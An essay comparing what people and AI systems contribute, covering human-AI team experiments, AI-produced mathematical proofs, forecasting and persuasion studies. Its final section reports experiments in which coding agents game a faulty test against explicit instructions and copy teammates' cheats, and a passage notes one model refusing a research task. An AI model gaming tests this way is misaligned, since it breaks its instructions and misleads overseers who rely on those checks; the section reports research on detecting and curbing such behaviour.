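In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, because all of these let people use information that others have gathered. They argue that people should think of the models this way and not as intelligent agents. In their view, a language model summarises an enormous amount of text much as a price summarises a market, and users can also rearrange that text in new ways. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants, and on the workers who rated the model's answers during training.

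Shalizi (2025), one of the paper's four authors, defines a cultural technology as one that changes how ideas pass between people. He describes language models as "a new form of information retrieval" rather than minds.

Farrell and his co-authors also argue that such technologies are useful only because individual people can observe a changing world, revise their beliefs and invent new goals. They accept that a machine could in principle do this too, but in 2025 they thought such machines were a long way off and that making language models larger would not produce one. They expected the models to be least accurate in situations that were new or rare in their training data. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi repeat that it is a mistake to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

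One reply is that an AI agent, unlike a library catalogue, can try an approach, notice that it has failed and try another. It doesn't need motives of its own to do this, because it can pursue a goal that someone has typed in. Later evidence also counts against the prediction about new situations. In 2026 AI systems proved theorems that nobody had proved before, so they had no existing proofs to retrieve. Developers now train models partly by rewarding answers that pass a test, which lets models learn methods that few people have written down.

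Farrell and colleagues are right that the models owe their abilities to human culture. But an engineer also learned algebra and the strengths of materials from other people, and we don't think of her as a kind of library. Where an AI system's abilities came from doesn't settle whether it still needs a person to work with.

### When a human reviewer helps

A person who reviews an AI system's answers can correct its mistakes but can also spoil its right answers. Suppose the questions are all yes-or-no, and the reviewer overturns half of the system's wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones. If the system alone is right in a fraction a of cases, then:

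Combined accuracy = a − 0.1a + 0.5(1 − a)

| System alone | Mistakes corrected | Right answers spoiled | System with reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 15% | 7% | 78% |
| 90% | 5% | 9% | 86% |
| 99% | 0.5% | 9.9% | 89.6% |

This reviewer helps until the system is right about 83% of the time and does harm after that, even though the reviewer is no worse at the job. To improve a system that is right 99% of the time, the same reviewer would have to overturn no more than about one right answer in 200.

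Chess went through a similar change. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, in 1997. The next year Kasparov and Veselin Topalov drew 3–3 in a match in Spain in which each used a chess program. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without programs a month earlier. In 2005 an online tournament allowed any combination of people and computers. Mixed teams beat the strongest machines playing alone, and two American amateurs with three computers finished ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill at directing their programs to look deeply into the right positions. At a similar event in 2014, teams won 53 games and programs alone won 42, though the totals depend partly on how many of each took part.

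People could contribute because the programs of that time misjudged certain positions, such as blocked ones where a plan takes many moves to have an effect. Later programs learned to evaluate positions from millions of games and made far fewer of these mistakes. Live Science reports that contests between people and machines are now pointless because the machine always wins. In top-level correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use any program, nearly all games now end in draws. This may be partly because perfect play probably leads to a draw, in which case a human partner would have nothing to add.

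Human partners remained useful in chess for at least 17 years after Deep Blue's victory, so a machine can beat the best person and still benefit from a person's help. This doesn't show how long people will remain useful in other fields.

### Experiments with human-AI teams

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Teams of people and AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

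The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, adding the AI raised performance by 0.46 standard deviations over people alone. When the AI did better, adding people lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations from the AI alone. In one experiment on identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%.

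Teams also tended to lose on tasks that involved choosing between options. Creative tasks, such as producing a text or an image, showed a small gain that could have been due to chance, but only about a tenth of the results came from them. Most of the experiments used systems much weaker than today's, and many gave people a single recommendation with no chance to discuss it, so the averages are a poor guide to current teams. The split between weaker and stronger AI is more likely to last, because a stronger AI leaves people fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers to spoil.

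In two newer medical experiments, doctors did better with AI than without it, but neither showed that they did better than the AI alone. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2025) gave 92 physicians difficult decisions about patient care. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43%, compared with about 36% for those with their usual resources, and GPT-4 alone did about as well as the physicians who used it. Selin Everett and colleagues (2025) had 70 clinicians work more closely with an AI. The clinician and the AI each made a diagnosis, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Accuracy was 75% with traditional resources, 82% when the clinician gave an opinion first and 85% when the AI did. The AI alone scored 90%, but the study was too small to show that it was better than the teams.

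People without medical training did much worse. Andrew Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. Language models given the full descriptions named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5%, which was no better than people who relied on whatever they would normally use at home. Some participants left out important symptoms, and others didn't pick the right suggestion from the answer. A real patient can't be removed from the process, because somebody has to report the symptoms, but a system that asked better questions would depend less on what the patient thinks to mention.

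The research organisation METR (2025) randomly assigned 246 software tasks to be done with or without AI. The 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI, although afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster. METR's later data, published in February 2026, suggested that AI had begun to save time. The new estimate probably missed some of the tasks where AI helped most, because by then many programmers avoided submitting tasks they might have to do without it. Neither study tested an AI agent working alone, so they don't show how much the programmers added to what an agent could do without them.

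All these experiments used models weaker than the best ones now available. Unless people get better at judging when to overrule an AI system, stronger models should make it harder for them to help. An organisation may still want a person to approve decisions so that someone is accountable for them, even if that doesn't make the decisions more accurate.

### Who did what in the Cohen–Lenstra proof

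Mathematics is a good field for comparing what people and AI contribute, because the steps leave a written record and software can check the result. Unlike chess, it also has no obvious upper limit.

In December 2026 Google DeepMind published a proof about how numbers break into factors. An ordinary whole number has only one factorisation into primes, but this can fail in larger number systems. If √−5 is allowed, for example, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5). An object called the class group measures how badly unique factorisation fails in each system.

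In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted how class groups behave on average. For number systems built from the square root of a negative number, they predicted that a class group contains an average of exactly two elements that give zero when five copies are added together, counting zero itself. Mathematicians had proved the matching statement for three in 1971. For five, they had not even shown that the average stays below some fixed number. The best earlier upper bound on the average grew roughly like X<sup>1/4</sup>, where X measures how far the count extends, so it was about 32 when X is a million.

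The proof came from Cogentic, a system of many AI agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4. Carlo Pagano, a number theorist at DeepMind and Concordia University who took his doctorate under Lenstra, steered the work, according to Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture*. A Chinese report, 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), gives the order of events:

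| Who | What they did |
|---|---|
| Cogentic | Reduced the bound on the average to a power of log X |
| Cogentic | Proved that the average stays below a fixed number |
| Research team | Pushed the system to find the exact value |
| Cogentic | Proved that the average is more than 1, then that it is exactly 2 |
| Pagano | Worked out the idea behind the proof and extended it to all odd primes |
| Cogentic and Aletheia2, another DeepMind agent | Used the general method to prove further results |
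| Cogentic | Wrote the main theorems in Lean, which checked them |

The central idea was to replace one hard relation with two easier ones. If x + x + x + x + x = 0, let y = x + x. Then x + x − y = 0 and y + y + x = 0. Each new relation has three terms instead of five, so the problem resembles two linked copies of the case mathematicians solved in 1971. Counting the solutions still produced errors that were hard to control. Cogentic used ergodic theory, which studies how moving points spread through a space over time, to show that these errors cancel out.

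People had little to do with organising this work. A coordinating program divides a problem into several directions, and separate agents attempt a proof in each. Some reviewing agents then look for mistakes in each draft, while others compare the drafts to find gaps they share. The reviewers treat every step as false until it is proved. If a draft fails, the system saves any correct parts and records dead ends so later agents can avoid them. The coordinator may not guess the answer or favour a particular approach.

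Like a research institution, this arrangement has specialists, peer review and a shared library. Farrell and colleagues had suggested building "society-like" groups of models that debate one another. Cogentic is such a group, but it did the discovering itself rather than helping people combine what they knew.

Pagano's contribution is harder to judge. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) describes both the first discovery and the later advances as the system's work under his guidance. According to 新智元, he understood the core of the proof only after Cogentic had finished it. He then generalised the method and gave it back to the agents. They used it to find a new proof of the 1971 theorem, to show that a positive proportion of quadratic number systems have a class group whose size is divisible by three, and to improve a bound for the prime seven.

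So a person clearly contributed to the later results, but we don't know whether he was needed, because nobody ran the agents without him to see if they would generalise the method themselves. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* that a week earlier Cogentic had produced six other papers with no human involvement after the initial prompt.

### Faster transforms and higher ranks

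OpenAI's work on the Fourier transform, which separates a signal such as a sound recording into its frequencies, left even less for people to do. The standard fast method for transforming n data points takes about n log n steps, and so does the best earlier method for multiplying two n-digit numbers. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that do both in slightly fewer steps.

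The improvement for multiplication was extremely small. The website Big O Speedrun gives the new bound as n(log n)<sup>1 − 0.00...016</sup>, where the 16 comes after 54 zeros. Ignoring constant factors, this saves less than one step in 10<sup>54</sup>, even for numbers with as many digits as there are atoms in the observable universe. The result matters to theory because many experts had believed n log n was the best possible bound.

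In November OpenAI proved that the minimum number of steps needed to compute the Fourier transform is about n√(log n) in the standard mathematical model. For 65,536 data points, the base-2 logarithm is 16 and its square root is 4, so the formula gives a quarter as many steps as the standard method's n log n. Constant factors could cancel that saving in practice. Lean checked this proof too. The question came from computer scientists, who had been asking for decades whether the standard method could be beaten.

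People play a larger part in the search for unusual elliptic curves. These curves have equations such as y² = x³ + Ax + B, and mathematicians look for points on them whose coordinates are fractions. A curve's rank is the number of independent points needed to generate all the others, apart from a finite set. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit.

In 2006 Noam Elkies found an elliptic curve of rank at least 28 by slicing a complicated surface, a K3 surface, into infinitely many elliptic curves, according to Quanta Magazine. It took 18 years to reach rank 29. In 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the cryptographer Ava Howell used an internal version of Claude to find curves of rank at least 30 and 31 within a few days. Bischoff, in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*, reports that they used a relatively simple prompt, though both knew a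 great deal about elliptic curves.

It is unclear how much of the method was Claude's. Until the summer of 2026, every known curve with a rank above 24 had come from slicing the same K3 surface. *An elliptic K3 surface X/Q(t) with Mordell-Weil rank 17, I* (2026) found that the new curves did not come from the slicing it studied, and noted that Alpöge and Howell had not said how they found them. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026) nevertheless traces the year's AI-assisted records to the technique that Elkies pioneered.

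Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li took back the record in October with a curve of rank at least 32, which theHigherGeometer (2026) described as the only known example. Andrej Dujella's record page, *Rank ≥ 32*, lists 32 points on the curve, so anyone with a computer can check the claim. This is probably the best example from 2026 of the value of an expert partner, because people who had worked on the method for years went further than two other experts with a powerful model. But the teams may have had different amounts of computing time, and one race can't separate the effect of computing time from that of expertise.

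### Problems chosen from a list

People chose the problem in all three cases, but the choice was easy because earlier mathematicians had spent decades working out which questions were important. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI published separate proofs of the same 1979 conjecture within hours of each other. The conjecture is that two classes of algebraic problem, VP and VNP, are different. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Lean verified both proofs. Picking a famous problem from a list takes much less judgement than inventing a good one, so these results give little evidence about whether AI can invent good problems.

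People also could not have directed the largest projects step by step. Shepherd (2026), in *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI*, summarises how OpenAI solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In the successful group, about 10,000 agents worked at once and found a solution in 88 hours. Writing it and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours. A supervisor who spent one minute on each agent's work would have needed 167 hours, almost twice as long as the search.

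Human ideas can enter such a project less visibly. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster publicly questioned whether OpenAI's work had drawn on private sessions he and Alpöge had held with the company's Codex. The dispute shows how hard it can be to trace who contributed an idea once it has passed through an AI system.

Checking a proof also now depends less on people reading it. Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in a Lean proof of 17 million lines. Reading it at one line per second, without stopping, would take 197 days. Linford (2026), in *Open checking certifies a Riemann proof made with Claude*, reports that volunteers ran the checking software on their own computers and certified the proof within a day.

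### Solving a problem and understanding it

A correct proof can still leave mathematicians unsatisfied. Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, suggested the Jacobian conjecture to Alpöge, who used Claude to resolve it. Mathew told Fortune (2026) that people could check the result, but "it would be nice to be able to tell a story". In his view, AI supplies the "how" of a result without the "why".

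In September 2026, 25 Fields Medal winners, including Terence Tao, argued in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but said that solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. On this view, a team of mathematicians that spends ten years on a conjecture also produces concepts, methods and people who know how to use them, and a finished proof doesn't replace all of these.

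The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted rules to address a similar concern. *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* states that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers, which appear publicly under the authors' names, and each paper needs a video of an author explaining it. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. The conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years.

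The medallists and the STOC organisers make human understanding part of the goal, which gives people a lasting role. An AI system working alone can't meet that goal, however good its proofs are, although it may be the best teacher available. Their position doesn't support the no-advantage claim, because neither group argues that people make the systems better at solving problems.

The distinction matters more to people who want to understand mathematics than to people who only want to use its results. A student who wants to know why class groups have a certain average size gains little from a proof she can't follow. A company that wants a faster algorithm can use one that none of its staff understands, much as an Ona hunter could use an arrow without knowing why each of the 14 steps in making it worked.

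## How AI with tools compares with people with tools

A company choosing between a team of engineers and an AI system would judge each with its tools available. The engineers would have libraries, software, notes and one another, while the AI system would have a search engine, a computer to run code on, stored files and other AI systems to work with. Few tests give both sides all of these resources, so what each side had to work with matters as much as the scores.

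### What tools add to an AI system

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge. According to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page of notes on the benchmark, Anthropic's April 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview answered 56.8% of them correctly by reasoning alone and 64.7% with web search and code. Tools therefore reduced its errors by about 18%. The testers blocked websites known to discuss the exam, so the gain probably did not come from looking up the answers.

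The tools also helped with a limit somewhat like working memory. A model can use only a certain amount of text at once, called its context and measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In this test, the system condensed its context every 50,000 tokens, or about 37,000 words, and continued from the shorter version. Like people, AI systems need notes, and condensing text into notes can lose details.

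AI systems can also do better by working with other models. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems with no published solutions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36. ProofCouncil, a program that academics built around Astra, solved nine for $1,888, which is over $900 for each extra solution. ProofCouncil also used models from Anthropic and Google (First Proof, *Third Batch Benchmark*, 2026), so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from better organisation and how much from more models and computing.

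### The limit set by human steps

Better tools help people too, but only with the steps that tools can do. Suppose a project takes one unit of time, a person has to do a share h of it, and tools do the rest s times faster than before. Then:

New time = h + (1 − h)/s

Speed-up = 1 ÷ [h + (1 − h)/s]

As s grows, the second term in the new time shrinks towards zero, so the speed-up cannot exceed 1/h. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a person has to do a fifth of the work, infinitely fast tools make the project five times faster. If an AI system then does the person's steps ten times faster, those steps take a fiftieth of the project's original time, and the limit rises to 50.

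Physical experiments add a delay that neither side can think its way past. Suppose a 100-day project contains 20 days of human thinking, 10 days of waiting for cells to grow, and 70 days of work that tools can do instantly:

| Who does the thinking | Thinking (days) | Waiting (days) | Total (days) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20 | 10 | 30 | 3.3 |
| AI, ten times faster | 2 | 10 | 12 | 8.3 |
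| AI, instantly | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The AI that thinks ten times faster finishes the work only 2.5 times as fast as the people. If the cells needed 50 days, it would finish only about 1.3 times as fast. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that much of the most valuable knowledge requires experiments on people or organisations, such as drug trials and changes in economic policy. They also argue that societies probably won't let AI developers expand such experiments quickly.

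This is a good reason to expect AI's lead to vary widely between fields. It doesn't remove the lead, because a better thinker might also need fewer experiments.

### Speed, memory and copying

Human tools have hardly changed how fast a person thinks. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared the speed of elite debaters and AI systems in live conversations about politics. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply, averaging 54 words. The AI systems' replies averaged 294 words and came after a delay of less than a second. A fast typist could copy 54 words in 27 seconds, so the debaters probably spent most of their time reading and thinking.

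Speed costs money, however. Engineers at the research firm SemiAnalysis were willing to pay six times the price for a model that ran 2.5 times faster. Speed also doesn't stop mistakes from adding up. If each of 200 steps is 99.5% likely to be right and nobody catches the errors, the whole chain is right only 37% of the time.

AI systems also move information from storage into reasoning faster than people do. Mythos Preview could process 37,000 words before condensing its context, and a person reading at average speed would need about 2.6 hours to read that many. It could process up to three million tokens in all, including its own reasoning, which would take a person almost 160 hours to read. Its advantage shrinks when a task outgrows its context, because it then has to work from a summary.

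The third difference is that software can copy a trained skill exactly. A model's abilities are stored in its weights, a large set of numbers, and any suitable computer running the same weights has the same abilities. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. Nobody had to train the agents one by one, whereas every new physician needs at least eleven years of training.

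A copy of an AI system has all of the original's skills from the start, but Hackenburg and colleagues' study of debaters shows how hard it is for people to acquire a skill from such a system. After losing to the AI, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions studying it. They could talk to it, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. They then wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims, but their effect on people's views rose by only one percentage point, which could be due to chance.

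Copies also have drawbacks. Each one needs computing power to run, and all of them share the same blind spots. Most released models also have fixed weights, so unlike a new employee, they don't keep what they learn on the job unless someone saves it in notes or retrains them. Within a single task, though, the best models now learn quickly, and may learn faster than a new employee. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, whose ARC-AGI-3 test puts players in unfamiliar environments. He said that Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels.

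### What AlphaGo Zero could do without human games

AlphaGo Zero is the clearest case of a machine doing without one part of human culture, the record of past games. People have studied Go for more than 2,000 years and recorded their best games. David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind gave the program the rules but none of those games. It began with random moves, and after each game it adjusted its estimates of which moves were good and which positions were winning. In three days it played 4.9 million games against itself. It then won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, the year before.

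During training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences that people had worked out over centuries, and later dropped some of them in favor of others. Someone who played ten games a day for 50 years would play 182,500 games, and the program played about 27 times that many in three days. It still depended on culture for its rules, its chips and its learning method, but not for knowledge of how to play well.

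Few tasks allow this much practice or have such a clear winner. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AlphaZero, a later program that learned chess the same way within hours, with self-driving cars. These cars also improve by driving, collecting data and driving again, but that process took more than two decades because an error can kill someone.

Mathematics is closer to Go, since proof-checking software can reject a bad proof without a real-world test, while medicine is closer to driving. Much AI research falls in between, because a computer can run the experiments but each one may take hours.

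### Experts and Claude on the same research tasks

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well people and models choose experiments. They created eight open-ended AI research problems, such as selecting training data for a language model. The person or model described each experiment in words, and a separate AI agent coded it, ran it and reported the result. The people tested were 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the human baseline.

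The two sides had most of the same tools:

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent to write and run code | Yes | Yes |
| Internet | Yes | Yes |
| Computing budget | 40 hours on one chip | The same |
| Paid reading before the task | None | 4–16 hours |
| AI help with designing or interpreting experiments | Is itself an AI | Forbidden |
| Average cost per attempt | $282 | $9,123 |

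Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best experts, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. If an expert needed all 40 hours to reach some score, a model with that efficiency would reach it in about 17. The comparison favors the experts in one respect, because it compares the model's average attempt with the best human attempt. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but leaving that task out for everyone barely changed the result.

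The experts could not ask an AI system what to try next or what a result meant, so they did not have all their tools. The test is therefore evidence against the idea that expert judgement still beats AI at this work, but it doesn't directly test the no-advantage claim. An expert who could consult Opus 5.5 might do better than either alone. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied by chance and then ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check whether its result was due to chance.

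The tasks also suited AI. Scoring usually took less than ten minutes, and the researcher always knew what counted as success. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' efficiency to 0.54 times. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance. No expert tried the harder version, so people might have lost just as much efficiency.

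Jaffe and Sherburn found no newly invented components in the 540 model solutions they classified, or in any of the experts' solutions. The lack of invention therefore doesn't distinguish models from people here, and it may reflect the kind of problem or the 40-hour limit.

Models' efficiency at reaching a given score has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months.

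TasteVal also leaves out the choice of problem. Anthropic built a test that comes closer to measuring this, called TASTE, from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Human researchers choose the proposal marked as better about 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scored 60% at its highest setting, compared with 50% for guessing. The test measures agreement with experienced researchers rather than whether the proposals succeed, so a model with better judgement than theirs would lose points when it disagreed with them.

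### Forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI has little room to outperform trained people at forecasting. They reason that chance makes some error unavoidable, and that trained people are already close to that minimum.

On ForecastBench, an ongoing test of forecasting, the best AI systems have caught up with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The scale gives 50 to someone who always answers "50%" and 100 to someone who is always certain and right. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports scores of 68.8 for the best AI systems, 68.9 for superforecasters and 62.8 for an ordinary person.

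However, the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, and the AI systems are now answering different ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* acknowledges that its adjustment for this difference becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes the same objection more forcefully, but Good Judgment has a financial interest in the outcome because it sells superforecasters' services.

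A tournament on the website Metaculus avoids this problem by comparing people and programs directly. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters finished 0.26 points per question ahead of a team of the ten best programs, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Four of the professionals still beat every individual program. A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places in a separate contest, the Metaculus Cup, in August.

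So far the prediction has held for accuracy, because AI has matched the best people without clearly passing them. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the reason, AI and human scores should stay close as models improve. If instead AI has only just caught up and is still improving faster than people, it should pull ahead within a few seasons.

AI can have a large practical advantage over human forecasters even when it is only equally accurate. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. A government that wants forecasts on 500 questions by Friday can't get them from such a team. The questions a government most needs answered are often conditional, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash, and Alexander adds that it is still uncertain how well AI handles these.

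### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues tested persuasion with 6,923 people. In their first three studies, each participant rated a political proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The researchers compared how much these ratings changed with how much they changed among people who had chatted about something neutral.

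Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 points. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win prizes of up to £1,000. AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more, and it still led by 4.1 points after the debaters' coaching.

The lead disappeared when the researchers made the AI write replies of about 51 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending each one. Narayanan and Kapoor consider speed irrelevant in most areas, but speed and length seem to account for the AI's whole lead in one of the two areas they picked as examples. The experiment changed both at once, so it can't show which mattered more. A human debater with a file of prepared paragraphs might close some of the gap, but would still have to find the right paragraph and fit it to the conversation.

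In the last study, AI raised more than three times as much real money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did. This still doesn't refute the prediction as worded, because nobody in these experiments did anything clearly against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed an earlier test in which people gave a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate willingly. The conversations were also all in text, so the canvassers could not use their voices or faces.

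The results undermine the reasoning behind the prediction, since people were evidently not near the limit of how persuasive a conversation can be. The debaters could presumably have matched the AI by pasting in its replies, but then they would have contributed nothing themselves.

### Whether AI agents build up a culture

If AI agents learn from one another's work, they might accumulate knowledge as human populations do. Vaid's experiments show that one agent readily adopts another's method, in this case a way of cheating. The agents had to write programs that passed several tests, but one test was faulty and a correct program would fail it. Their instructions forbade writing code just to get past the test.

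Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, they could read a shared record of earlier submissions. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The agents that followed a teammate's cheat took the idea but wrote their own code.

Cheating spread among AI agents even when the cheats were rejected. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw one also cheated. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, where each agent could see six neighbours' work, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. The models differed sharply, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

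The habit weakened when one agent handed over to another. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and stayed in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only written notes, it cheated 39% of the time. Notes can therefore lose much of what an agent has picked up, as they do between people.

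This is social learning, but not yet cumulative culture, because the agents didn't improve the cheat over many generations. Cogentic's shared record of proven steps and dead ends comes closer, but it is evidence of accumulation within a research project, not of a lasting culture that agents carry between projects.

Populations of AI agents could benefit from exact copying and very fast communication. They may also lack variety, because thousands of copies of one model tend to try similar things. Like people, they need a reliable way to tell which methods are worth copying. In Vaid's experiments, a faulty test rewarded cheating. A warning from an honest agent cut the number of cheating agents from 61 of 80 to 12, and a second warning cut it to 2. But once the cheat was marked as accepted in the record, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.
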